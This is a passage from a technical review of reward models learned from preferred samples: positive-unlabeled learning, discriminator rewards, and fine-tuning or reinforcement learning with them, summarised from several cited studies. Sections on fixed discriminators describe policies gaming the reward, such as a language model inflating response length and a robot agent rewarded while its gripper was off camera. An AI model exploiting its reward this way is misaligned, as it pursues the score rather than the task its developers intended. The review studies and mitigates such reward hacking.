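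PU learning therefore does not replace cleaning the preferred set. It removes the false assumption that every generator output is bad, but it assumes instead that the generator's good outputs resemble the preferred samples in every way. This is more plausible when the preferred samples come from the generator itself.

### Xu and Denil's experiments

The main evidence for PU rewards comes from simulated robots. Xu and Denil used three tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red block on a blue one. For each task, an agent trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, 50 each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. They then trained a second agent on the discriminator's score alone. The discriminator received only camera images, while the agent received numerical readings such as joint positions, so problems with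 vision could affect only the reward.

They compared the original GAIL, GAIL with heavy data augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and noise), and PU versions with and without clipping. They ran each version five times per task.

Every method came close to the expert at walking. On lifting, the original GAIL's discriminator overfitted from the start and the agent failed to learn. Augmentation fixed this, but the clipped PU version learned faster and ended higher, near the expert's level. On stacking, the augmented GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The clipped PU version performed much better, though still below the best possible performance. Both used the same augmentation, so it can't explain the PU version's advantage.

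Xu and Denil also tracked how the discriminators classified demonstrations and failed attempts held out of training on the lifting task. Both discriminators classified the failed attempts as failures. GAIL's discriminator overfitted, so it continued to classify its training demonstrations as successes but did so for fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The PU discriminator classified 100% of the training and held-out demonstrations as successes throughout.

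As the agent improved, the PU discriminator accepted more of its attempts, and the accepted share settled near η, which was 0.5. The loss pushes the discriminator to accept about that share, so this result isn't independent evidence that half the attempts succeeded, although Xu and Denil read it as a correct estimate.

The results depended heavily on η. On lifting, low values made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, and high values made it classify everything as a success. A value of 0.5 gave the best discriminator accuracy and agent performance. The published settings were 0.25 for walking and 0.7 for stacking. Finding the best value on lifting involved comparing results against known failures and the task's true reward, which a user with only a preferred set does not have.

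In a further test, Xu and Denil deliberately added a source cue. They changed the irrelevant objects on the table from cubes to longer blocks, so that a discriminator could recognise a demonstration without looking at the robot arm. The PU version still beat GAIL. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since a cue that separates the groups perfectly lowers the limit on η to zero. The PU version may have done better because the clipped loss stops rewarding separation beyond some point, so training does less to perfect the network's use of the cue. As Xu and Denil point out, however, the loss only encourages the network to accept some share of the attempts, and the network's own tendencies determine which ones.

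They also used a PU discriminator to filter the rewards from a separate reward model trained on states with known rewards. The discriminator treated those states as positives and the agent's states as unlabelled, and the agent received the model's reward only where the discriminator's score exceeded 0.5. Without this filter, an agent that had dropped the object kept receiving high rewards while its gripper was out of the camera's view. With it, the reward stopped as soon as the gripper left the frame, and the agent did about as well at lifting as one trained on the true reward. A developer who already has a reward model trained on preference labels could use the same filter to withhold reward from outputs unlike the labelled ones.

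The clipped formula above matches the paper's general form and is a better basis for an implementation than the paper's expanded version for GAIL or its printed algorithm. The expanded version swaps the expert's and the agent's data in the clipped term, and the algorithm gives the same update whether or not that term is too low.

### Training once on a fixed pool

GAIL keeps producing new attempts during training. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed store of recorded episodes, which is closer to the situation of a developer who generates a batch of outputs once and then scores them. Its method, ORIL, learns a reward from a few demonstrations and the stored episodes, uses it to score everything in the store, and trains a policy on the scored data without any new attempts.

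For each of four robot-arm tasks, they started with 8,000 recorded episodes and took a small random sample of the successful ones, between 161 and 298 per task, as demonstrations. The remaining successes stayed in the unlabelled pool, so the pool contained positives, and these resembled the demonstrations because both came from the same recordings. The PU assumption therefore holds much better here than it would for a preferred set from an outside source.

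The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, for two of the tasks over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 312 | 300 |
| ORIL with the PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| ORIL with ordinary cross-entropy | 173 | 232 |
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |

The last row gives every demonstration 1 and every other episode 0, including the successes, as a completely overfitted discriminator would. Ordinary cross-entropy with augmentation recovers much of the lost performance, and the PU loss adds 41 points on sliding and 25 on stacking. Leaving out both the PU loss and an alternative remedy for false negatives lowered performance on three of the four tasks.

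Żołna and colleagues used only half of the unlabelled episodes to train the reward model and then scored all of them, to reduce the harm from scoring episodes that the model had been trained on as negatives.

### Choosing η and raising it

The most direct way to estimate η is to have a user mark which of 100 generator outputs they would accept. If they accept 40, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. This requires human judgement, but only of single outputs, and far fewer of them than a reward model trained on comparisons would need. If the preferred set is 90% good, dividing 0.40 by 0.90 gives the limit of 0.444, provided the two groups differ only in quality.

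The discriminator's AUC on held-out data provides a second check. A preferred sample outscores a positive output half the time on average, because both come from the same distribution, and it outscores a negative one at most every time. So the AUC can't exceed $1-\eta/2$, and therefore

$$\eta \le 2\,(1-\text{AUC})$$

PARED's AUC of 0.833 for adults would limit η to 0.33, and its AUC of 0.910 for children would limit it to 0.18. The ideal discriminator in the watermark example has an AUC of 0.974, which limits η to about 0.05. If a user had accepted 40 of 100 outputs, that would suggest an η of about 0.4, far above the 0.05 limit, so the preferred set probably differs from the good outputs in something other than quality.

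If the estimates are uncertain, a low η is safer. In theory it leaves the ranking unchanged, although it gives the preferred samples less weight in training. A value above the limit can ruin the ranking.

η should rise during reinforcement learning because more of the policy's outputs become good. In the running example, its limit is 0.444 when 40% of the generator's outputs are good, 0.667 at 60% and 0.889 at 80%. At 90%, the policy matches the preferred set and the limit reaches 1. If the pool also contains outputs from earlier in training, the pool's share of positives rises more slowly.

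If the developer refits the discriminator when 80% of the policy's outputs are good but leaves η at 0.4, good outputs score only 0.45 and bad ones 0.20. With $-\log(1-D)$, the reward Xu and Denil used, the gap between them falls from 2.234 to 0.375. Raising η to 0.8 gives scores of 0.90 and 0.40 and a gap of 1.792, which is most of the original gap. With $\log D$, the gap is 0.811 at both values of η.

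Xu and Denil kept η fixed throughout and acknowledged that this isn't strictly correct. They suggested a schedule or a running estimate but tested neither. A developer who refits only a few times could have the user count again each time, using a few dozen new outputs. Starting with the high η that suits the end of training would be a mistake, because it would exceed the limit at the beginning.

### Selecting a discriminator without negatives

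After setting η, the developer still has to choose a learning rate, a network size and a stopping point. Accuracy at separating preferred samples from generator outputs is a poor guide to these choices, as the previous sections explained, and measuring accuracy at separating good outputs from bad ones seems to require labelled bad outputs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many PU studies use labelled negatives to choose their settings, even though PU learning is meant to work without them. They compared 17 PU algorithms using two measures that need only positives and unlabelled data.

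Proxy accuracy is the share of unlabelled samples that the classifier rejects plus 2η times the share of held-out positives that it accepts. Its expected value equals the true accuracy plus η, so the classifier with the highest expected value is also the most accurate. The measure depends on a good estimate of η.

Proxy AUC is the AUC between held-out positives and unlabelled samples, with all the unlabelled samples treated as negative. The positives among them pull every classifier's AUC towards one half by the same proportion, so the classifiers stay in the same order. Proxy AUC can be computed without knowing η, the fraction of unlabelled samples that are positive. With η = 0.4, a true AUC of 0.90 becomes a proxy AUC of 0.74.

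Proxy AUC suits a reward model better because it measures ranking, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is. On an image-classification task in the benchmark, the version of the P3MIX-E algorithm with the best proxy AUC had a true AUC of 92.6% but an accuracy of exactly 50%, no better than guessing. It ranked the images well but put the threshold in the wrong place, which wouldn't affect best-of-N selection.

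Both measures depend on the positives in the pool resembling the known ones. In the watermark example, proxy AUC would be highest for the discriminator that relies most on the watermark. Proxy AUC can help a developer choose between networks once the set is clean, but it can't show that the set is clean.

No algorithm did best in every test. Dist-PU beat the clipped loss of Kiryo and colleagues on the first of two CIFAR-10 image tasks, with an AUC of 94.6% against 93.1%, but did worse on the second, with 82.5% against 86.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that some early, simple methods already work well, so a developer has little reason to look for anything more elaborate than the clipped loss.

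The benchmark also revealed that when the user picks the preferred set from the generator's own outputs, it is easy to make the mistake of removing those samples from the unlabelled pool. Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs are good and the user picks 200 of them. Only 200 of the remaining 800 are good, so the share of positives in the pool falls from 40% to 25%, and a loss with η = 0.4 subtracts too much. The fix is to keep the picked samples in the unlabelled pool when computing its loss, while also using them as positives.

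On the first CIFAR-10 task, this correction raised the accuracy of the clipped loss from 82.0% to 85.5%. Its effect on ranking was smaller and less consistent. With settings chosen by proxy AUC, the true AUC rose from 92.3% to 93.1% on the same task but fell from 86.1% to 85.1% on a task built from ImageNette, another image collection. The correction isn't needed if the preferred set comes from a separate source, because collecting that set doesn't remove anything from the pool.

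### Learning from what users copy

Work on language models has begun to use PU learning, though mostly with data that differ from a preferred set.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on what users do with a chatbot's answers. Answers that users copy count as positive. The rest are unlabelled, because people often read a useful answer without copying it. Both the positive and the unlabelled answers come from the chatbot, so their wording doesn't reveal a difference in source, as it might if the preferred answers came from elsewhere.

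The difficulty is that copying depends on more than quality. People copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation, so the unlabelled answers to different kinds of request contain different shares of good ones, and a single η can't describe them all. The proposed method, ImplicitRM, therefore trains two networks. One estimates the chance $g$ that the user likes an answer, and the other the chance $t$ that the user is in a position to act on it. The chance that an uncopied answer is good is then

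$$\frac{g\,(1-t)}{1-g\,t}$$

For an answer with $g = 0.8$, this probability is 0.29 if users nearly always copy good answers of that kind ($t = 0.9$) and 0.78 if they rarely do ($t = 0.1$). ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as soft labels and updates them during training. The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if the probabilities are correct, but the data can't guarantee that they are, because copying reveals only the product of $g$ and $t$. An answer that nobody copies could be bad, or good but of a kind that people don't copy.

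To test the method, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with known ratings, split the answers into good and bad, and simulated the copying. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explains.

| Training loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers as negatives | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| PU loss without clipping | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
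| Clipped PU loss | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The clipped loss does better than the unclipped one on all three datasets, and both do much better than the model that treats uncopied answers as negatives. But R² penalises scores that are too low overall, even if they are in the right order. Treating good answers as negatives lowers scores in this way, so the table probably overstates the benefit for a reward model that only has to rank answers.

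A second experiment used GRPO and is more relevant because GRPO's rescaling removes most differences of scale. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several of the reward models and had another language model judge the safety of its answers. On the HarmBench safety test, Qwen scored 0.838 with the reward model trained on uncopied answers as negatives and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. They didn't include the clipped PU loss in this comparison, so its effect on a trained policy is unknown.

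The simulation also leaves out the problem that motivated ImplicitRM. Whether a simulated user acts depends on how good the answer is, not on whether the request was a factual question or casual conversation. The results are good evidence that missing positives matter, but weaker evidence of how well the method would handle real differences in what people copy.

### One author against the others

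*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses PU learning to make a language model write like a particular person. The positives are texts by that person, and the unlabelled pool consists of texts by other people. The loss does not use the generator's own outputs. Other people's texts share most of what makes a text suitable, such as the normal form of a headline, so training against them as plain negatives would teach the model to avoid those shared qualities.

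Their method, C-BPO, has no separate discriminator. It scores texts through the model's own probabilities, as DPO does, and the model learns through a clipped PU loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = R^{+}_{\text{target}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\; R^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,R^{-}_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The constant α replaces η. Since the target person wrote none of the texts in the pool, α can't be the share that belongs to them. The paper reinterprets it as how much the two groups' preferences overlap, and estimates it from numerical representations of their texts. As expected, a higher α worked best when the other writers were similar to the target person.

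The next table compares three ways of training Mistral-7B on five writing tasks. The measure is ROUGE-1, the overlap between the words the model produced and those the person wrote.

| Task | Person's texts only (SFT) | Others as plain negatives (BCO) | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
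| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

Using other people's texts as plain negatives gave worse results on every task than leaving them out. The PU correction made them useful, although the gains are modest and word overlap is a crude measure of whether a text suits someone. C-BPO is also sensitive to α and requires access to other people's writing, both of which the paper lists as limitations.

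A person's own writing isn't quite the same as a preferred set, since people don't always write what they would most like to read. But the choice of comparison group could be useful for preferred sets too. A discriminator that compares one user's favourite photographs with the generator's outputs can just learn to recognise photographs. If it compares them with photographs that other people chose, it can't rely on that cue, and more of what it learns should be the user's taste. However, it wouldn't have trained on any generated images, so its scores for them might be unreliable.

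### One reference answer for each prompt

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) uses PU learning in the setting closest to training from a preferred set. It trains a small language model to imitate a stronger one. For each prompt, the stronger model writes one answer, which serves as the known positive, and the small model writes several, which are unlabelled. Both groups of answers therefore have the same prompts.

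The method has the small model read the reference answer and rate its own candidates against it, then uses the ratings as soft labels for a variant of GRPO. Because it trains no discriminator, it avoids fitting a network to a few hundred samples. But it requires a reference for every training prompt, and the quality of the reward depends on how well a small model can judge its own answers.

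## Selecting outputs and fine-tuning the generator with the score

The harder a developer optimises the discriminator's score, the more errors in the score matter. Best-of-N sampling only chooses among outputs the generator already makes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) change the generator to fit a batch of scored outputs. Online reinforcement learning optimises the score hardest, because it keeps sampling new outputs and trains the generator towards those that score well, including any that exploit a flaw in the score.

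### Choosing the best of several outputs

In the running example, 40% of the generator's outputs are good. The chance that ten outputs include at least one good one is $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%, so a perfect scorer would pick a good output from ten that often. A scorer whose scores are unrelated to quality would pick a good one 40% of the time, regardless of the number of outputs.

Best-of-N also limits the harm a bad score can do. Best-of-N can return an output only if the generator draws it, so it can't make any output more than N times as likely as it is under the generator alone. If one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score, best-of-10 returns such an output at most 1% of the time. The same limit applies to good outputs. If only 1% of the generator's outputs are good, best-of-10 with a perfect scorer finds one only 9.6% of the time.

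The gain from selection can be small even when the discriminator separates the two groups well. Wiliński and colleagues used PARED's score to choose among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the top-scoring response with another picked at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Excluding ties, the top-scoring response won 62.7% of comparisons for children and 54.1% for adults, but the 95% confidence interval for adults (48.8% to 59.3%) includes the 50% expected if selection had no benefit.

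The same discriminators had AUCs of 0.833 and 0.910 at separating GPT-5.1's responses from GPT-OSS-20B's, but best-of-N is harder because it requires ranking several responses by one model to the same prompt. The 16 responses were also fairly similar, so there may have been little to gain by choosing among them.

### Fine-tuning on the scored outputs

For both SFT and DPO, GAN-RM has the generator make ten images per prompt and scores them with the discriminator. SFT trains on the highest-scoring image, and DPO pairs that image with the lowest-scoring one. After fine-tuning, a user needs to generate only one image per prompt instead of ten.

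Sampling takes most of the compute time. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 pairs, which at one pair per prompt means generating 200,000 images. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampling took 24 hours and training took 2 hours on four RTX 5880 Ada GPUs, a total of 104 GPU-hours. With SDXL, sampling took 32 hours and training took 4 hours on four faster H800s. For video, they generated only three clips per prompt and trained on 5,000 pairs. Sampling took 24 hours and training took 2 hours.

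Generating fewer outputs per prompt saves time but makes the pairs less informative. With a perfect scorer, 99.4% of the pairs in the running example would contrast a good output with a bad one if each prompt had ten outputs, but only 72% would if each had three.

DPO can also change the generator more than SFT does. The ideal result of one round of SFT is the best-of-N distribution, so the N-fold limit still holds. DPO on these pairs has no such limit. The output the discriminator scores higher always wins, so the pairs never contradict each other, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the generator makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Only the end of training stops this change. When people label the pairs, they sometimes disagree, so the loss is lowest at a finite ratio between the two outputs' probabilities.

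Liu and colleagues' results mostly fit this ordering. The last four rows come from the safety experiment, which didn't test SFT.

| Measure | Original | Best-of-10 | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.040 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.240 |
| ImageReward, SDXL | 0.790 | 0.890 | 0.915 | 0.893 |
| Inappropriate content, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 42 | 34 | – | 18 |
| Inappropriate content, SDXL | 51 | 43 | – | 17 |
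| CLIPScore, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.698 | 0.659 | – | 0.591 |
| CLIPScore, SDXL | 0.673 | 0.671 | – | 0.613 |

On safety, DPO removed far more inappropriate content than best-of-10, but its images matched their prompts less closely. Some of that loss is intended, since a safe image can't closely match an unsafe prompt. But GAN-RM's discriminator doesn't see the prompt, so its score doesn't penalize the generator for ignoring the harmless parts of the prompt.

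For Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT did much better than the best-of-10 selection it imitates. One round of ideal SFT shouldn't do that, so Liu and colleagues may have run several rounds, as their algorithm allows. For SDXL, SFT, DPO and best-of-10 selection did about equally well, so a developer could reasonably use SFT and avoid DPO, which pushes the generator harder.

### Online reinforcement learning

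In online reinforcement learning, the generator learns from its newest outputs. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps, and Adv-GRPO treats each step as an action. Ordinary sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so training has no action probabilities to raise or lower. Adv-GRPO therefore builds on Flow-GRPO, which adds fresh noise at every step.

In each iteration, Stable Diffusion 3 generates 16 images per prompt, using ten denoising steps. The discriminator scores the finished images, and GRPO converts each score into an advantage, which measures the score relative to the group's average. Training then makes the generator more likely to take the denoising steps that produced above-average images and less likely to take those that produced below-average ones. To save computation, each update uses only two of the ten steps, picked at random from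 the noisier half of the process. Clipping limits how much the probability of a step can change in one update. The discriminator trains on the new images as negatives and the reference images as positives, but how often depends on the version. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that about 1,000 iterations on eight H100 GPUs were enough.

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, small differences in score can affect the policy as much as large ones. Scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. As the policy approaches the preferred set, a refitted discriminator's scores cluster around 0.5, but GRPO keeps updating the policy as strongly as before on the small differences that remain. A developer can skip groups whose scores hardly vary, or stop training once the scores cluster.

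Groups without any good outputs are a problem early in training. If 1% of outputs are good, 85% of groups of 16 contain none, and in those groups GRPO can only reward the least bad outputs.

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty. *The Image as Its Own Reward* compared this penalty with refitting the reward model, PickScore. The original generator's average PickScore was 21.70. Training against a fixed PickScore raised the average to 22.82. With a KL penalty added, it rose only to 21.84, because the penalty restrained all changes, useful or not. Refitting PickScore instead raised it to 22.78, nearly the full increase.

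### Why a fixed discriminator fails

Once training changes the generator, a fixed discriminator has to score outputs unlike any it was trained on. Reinforcement learning then pushes the generator toward outputs that the discriminator scores too highly.

PARED provides the clearest test of this. Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for 1,250 updates, either keeping the first discriminator throughout or refitting it as the policy changed. The results below are win rates against the original Qwen model, excluding ties.

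| Starting model | Features | Fixed discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| After SFT | All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| After SFT | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The fixed discriminator did the most damage when training started from the SFT model. That model already won 79.0% of its comparisons, so training against the fixed score made it considerably worse. In that run, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, whereas with refitting it ended near 648.

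The discriminator's weights show why longer responses earned more reward. For a response rated 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, lengthening it from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the estimated odds that it is a demonstration by about 16 for adults and 9 for children, ignoring the topic terms. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the policy was rewarded for moving away from them. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ didn't prevent this.

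The choice of starting model may matter because SFT had already removed most of the differences between the model's outputs and the demonstrations. In the refitted run from the SFT model, the discriminator's initial AUC was only 0.522, barely better than chance. A discriminator fitted to such similar groups has little reliable information, but training optimises the policy against the discriminator's weights just as hard. In training from the original model, the initial AUC was 0.831, and even the fixed discriminator didn't cause a large increase in length.

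With length removed from the features, the two schedules differed by less than two percentage points. To use this remedy, a developer has to know which feature to remove, which is feasible with eight named features but much harder with CLIP's 768 numbers.

### What an AUC below one half means

By the end of the run that started from the SFT model, the fixed discriminator's held-out AUC had fallen to 0.076. Although it had learned to rank demonstrations higher, it now scored a random policy response above a random demonstration about 92% of the time. With refitting, AUC ended near 0.54.

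An AUC slightly below one half can reflect real improvement. In the running example, a policy trained against a fixed discriminator at $\beta = 0.5$ produces 99.2% good outputs, compared with 90% in the preferred set, and the AUC is 0.454. Even a policy with only good outputs would only lower the AUC to 0.45, because most preferred samples are also good and tie with the policy's outputs.

A value near 0.08 means the policy is producing outputs that score higher than almost all the preferred samples. The operator should stop training, compare these outputs with the preferred samples on simple measurements such as length, and read some of the highest-scoring ones. If they aren't clearly better than the preferred samples, the policy is exploiting the score, and the operator should return to an earlier version of the policy.

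An AUC near one half after refitting is some evidence that the policy matches the preferred set, but not proof. In the refitted run that started from the SFT model, a standard statistical measure of the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236. PARED's discriminator can miss such differences because it compares only averages.

### When to refit

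GAN-RM refits once per round. It trains the discriminator on the current generator's images, scores new images, fine-tunes the generator with DPO and starts again. The preferred set stays the same throughout. Liu and colleagues measured FID after each round:

| Stage | FID, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.06 | 62.83 |
| After round 1 | 66.20 | 62.36 |
| After round 2 | 64.98 | 62.13 |
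| After round 3 | 63.61 | 61.95 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first round produced 69% of the total improvement. No run continued training against the first discriminator, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from refitting the discriminator. The DPO results in the earlier table have the same FID as the third round, so they required three rounds of training. The paper doesn't specify whether the 24 hours of sampling covers one round or all three. If it covers one, the full procedure for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take 78 hours on four GPUs.

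Training too long between refits can make the policy overshoot. Suppose the developer uses the ideal log-odds as the reward, resets the KL reference to the latest policy in each round and trains until the policy reaches its optimum. Let $L_t$ be the policy's log-odds of producing a good output in round $t$, and $L_p$ the same quantity for the preferred set. Then

$$L_{t+1} - L_p = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\,(L_t - L_p)$$

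At $\beta = 2$, each round halves the remaining distance, so the share of good outputs rises from 40% to 71.0%, 82.4% and 86.7%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the share jumps to 99.2% in the first round and falls back to 40% in the second, because after the first round bad outputs are rarer in the policy than in the preferred set and the refitted discriminator rewards them. Below 0.5, the swings grow. Such swings are less likely in real training, which usually stops well short of the optimum. But a developer who sees quality rise and fall from round to round should take smaller steps or refit more often.

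Adv-GRPO refits PickScore only when generated images outscore the references, which avoids needless updates to a scorer that already works. But this trigger responds only after the policy has overtaken the references, and it can miss reward hacking if the references have an advantage that the policy can't copy. If camera noise gives photographs a high score, for instance, the policy could exploit some other flaw without ever outscoring them. The version that uses DINO features refits throughout because its scoring head starts untrained.

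After a warm-up of five updates, PARED refits its discriminator on every batch of new responses. Half of the training weight goes to the initial data, and half goes to a replay buffer that holds responses from the last 30 updates and the demonstrations for the same prompts. A response loses 10% of its weight with each update, so responses from the latest six updates account for about half of the buffer's weight. Refitting a logistic model with 44 weights takes very little compute, and Gemma has to rate the new responses anyway.

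Keeping the initial data makes the reward fade more slowly. Suppose the policy in the running example has reached 80% good outputs. Refitting on its newest outputs alone would shrink the gap in log-odds from 2.603 to 0.811. With PARED's weighting, the negatives are effectively 60% good, halfway between the original 40% and the current 80%, so the gap shrinks only to 1.792. Even if all the policy's outputs were good, the gap would still favour good outputs. The drawback is that a source cue also keeps its influence for longer, since half of the negatives still come from the original policy.

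### Rewarding each step of a faster image model

Many diffusion models take dozens of steps to make an image, so developers often train a faster model, the student, to imitate the slower one in a few steps. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning with GRPO to one such method, DMD2. DMD2 already trains a discriminator to distinguish reference images from the student's, and AdvDMD also uses the discriminator's score as the reward.

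Adv-GRPO gives all the steps behind an image the same reward, based on the finished image. AdvDMD's discriminator can score noisy, unfinished images, so each step gets its own reward. GRPO compares that reward with the rewards at the same step for the other images in a group of 32. The student therefore gets credit for a good early step even if a later one spoils the image.

The scores mean little at first, because the student makes poor images and the discriminator has had little training. AdvDMD therefore runs the imitation updates more often early on and delays most of the reinforcement learning. It also updates the discriminator five times for each generator update. Imitation and reinforcement learning use the same sampled images, which saves time. Training took about 18 hours on eight H20 GPUs for images 512 pixels wide.

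On DPG-Bench, which tests how well images follow detailed prompts, the four-step student scored 84.65. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 84.55 in 40 steps, and a four-step student trained with DMD2 alone scored 82.38. However, Wang and colleagues report the same 84.65 for a version whose reward includes HPS and CLIPScore, and 84.06 for a version with the discriminator alone. The best result thus appears to depend partly on HPS, which was trained on preference labels, but the discriminator provided most of the improvement over DMD2.

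Wang and colleagues also trained four-step models with fixed rewards. The model trained with HPS as the reward had a higher HPS score than the 40-step model (0.324 versus 0.282), but it scored lower on a separate measure of image quality (3.91 versus 4.14), and its images were blurry. These runs left out the imitation training, so part of the loss in quality may come from taking only four steps.

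### Training the sampling settings instead of the generator

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and train a small network to control how it samples. *AdaGen* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) uses such a network to choose settings at each step, such as how much noise to remove and how strongly the image should follow its label or prompt. A discriminator scores the finished image. It trains in alternation with the control network, using real images as positives.

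This gives the policy few ways to exploit the score, because the policy can't add to what the generator has learned. Fixed rewards still caused problems when Ni and colleagues optimised the settings for them. Optimising for FID achieved a good value of 2.56, but many images looked poor. Optimising for ImageReward produced attractive images, but they were similar in style. Using the discriminator as the reward balanced variety and quality better, and improved the FID of the image generator DiT-XL from 3.31 to 2.19 in 16 steps.

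They then kept the discriminator for best-of-N selection. Its scores were still useful after training, perhaps because the frozen generator's images remained distinguishable from real ones. For DiT-XL, choosing the best of two images lowered FID from 2.19 to 2.06, and choosing the best of six lowered it to 1.91. For MaskGIT-L, FID was lowest with four images, at 1.81, and rose to 1.90 with seven. FID penalises a lack of variety as well as poor quality, so choosing from too many images can worsen it by reducing variety, even if each chosen image looks good.

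### Training a critic alongside a language model

In 2025, Cai and colleagues introduced RARO, which applies the same alternating training to text reasoning problems where example answers exist but no program can check a new one. As Wiliński and colleagues describe it, RARO trains a critic to tell an expert's answer from the policy's when comparing the two, together with a policy trained to make that difficult.

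Comparing answers to the same question keeps the question's subject and difficulty from affecting the result. It also suits reasoning, where the critic can look for where two answers diverge. But the critic still learns to recognize who wrote an answer, so it could identify the expert by a distinctive proof layout as easily as by a correct step. The method also needs an expert answer for every training question, which a collection of liked samples doesn't provide.

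If a program can check the answer, the developer can combine its verdict with the discriminator's score. VARL, the method that Damani and colleagues used for bug fixes and arithmetic puzzles, multiplies the two:

$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\,D(x,y)$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. A correct answer's reward is therefore its discriminator score, while a wrong answer's reward is 0 however closely it resembles the demonstrations. This means the discriminator influences only how the policy solves the problem.

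Adding the scores is less safe than multiplying them. For images containing text, Adv-GRPO uses a weighted sum of the text's accuracy and the image's similarity to a reference. If accuracy has a weight of 0.3 and similarity 0.7, an image with completely wrong text and a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.63, more than the 0.51 for an image with correct text and a similarity of 0.3. Multiplying is better when an output that fails the check should earn nothing. A weighted sum makes more sense when partial success has some value, or when correct outputs are so rare that multiplication would leave almost every reward at zero.

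### Training on the preferred set without a reward model

SFT on the preferred samples is the simplest alternative. It raises their probability directly, without a discriminator or new outputs from the generator. It can also teach the generator to produce outputs it never produces on its own, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning can work only with outputs it produces at least occasionally. If hardly any of the generator's outputs are good, SFT should come first.

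But SFT needs a prompt for each sample, and the generator can easily memorise a few hundred samples. SFT also trains the generator to copy everything in the samples, including watermarks, and doesn't identify which of the generator's existing tendencies should be removed. A discriminator can use samples without prompts, and best-of-N works even when the developer has no access to the generator's weights. The two approaches also combine well. PARED's best result came from reinforcement learning after SFT on the same demonstrations.

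Another option is DPO with each preferred sample as the better output and one of the generator's own outputs for the same prompt as the worse. It takes little more compute than SFT and gives the generator examples of what to avoid. However, DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities, so training can make the preferred sample less likely. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of the preferred sample by 5 and that of the generator's output by 10, the loss at $\beta = 0.5$ still falls from 0.693 to 0.079.

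This is most likely to cause problems when the preferred samples are unlike anything the generator would produce. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiments, DPO did not improve the original Qwen model but did help after SFT. DPO is a good choice when the generator already produces similar outputs, the preferred samples come with prompts, and the developer wants to avoid the complexity of reinforcement learning.

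Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeats this kind of training in rounds. The demonstrations are always the preferred answers, and the latest version of the model generates new rejected answers each round. As in DPO, the score comes from the model's own probabilities, so SPIN doesn't need a separate discriminator. In theory, training settles once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, so SPIN has the same ceiling as a refitted discriminator. It suits a developer who has many demonstrations with prompts and the compute to generate new answers every round, but it doesn't produce a small scorer to inspect or use with another generator.

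Feature matching replaces the discriminator with a comparison of averages. If the preferred answers average 0.8 on some feature and the policy's answers average 0.6, the policy earns reward for raising that feature until the averages match. Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the internal activations of a frozen language model as the features. According to Wiliński and colleagues, EBFT computes the reward directly from the averages and also trains on the demonstrations themselves, as SFT does.

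Feature matching has no discriminator to overfit or refit, and the reward for a feature disappears once the policy's average matches that of the preferred answers. This makes it attractive when adversarial training is unstable and the developer trusts the chosen features. But equal averages can hide large differences. If every preferred answer scores 0.8 on a feature, a policy whose answers score 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half has the same average. PARED's discriminator would detect this difference because it also uses the squares of its features.

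## Checking the score against human preferences

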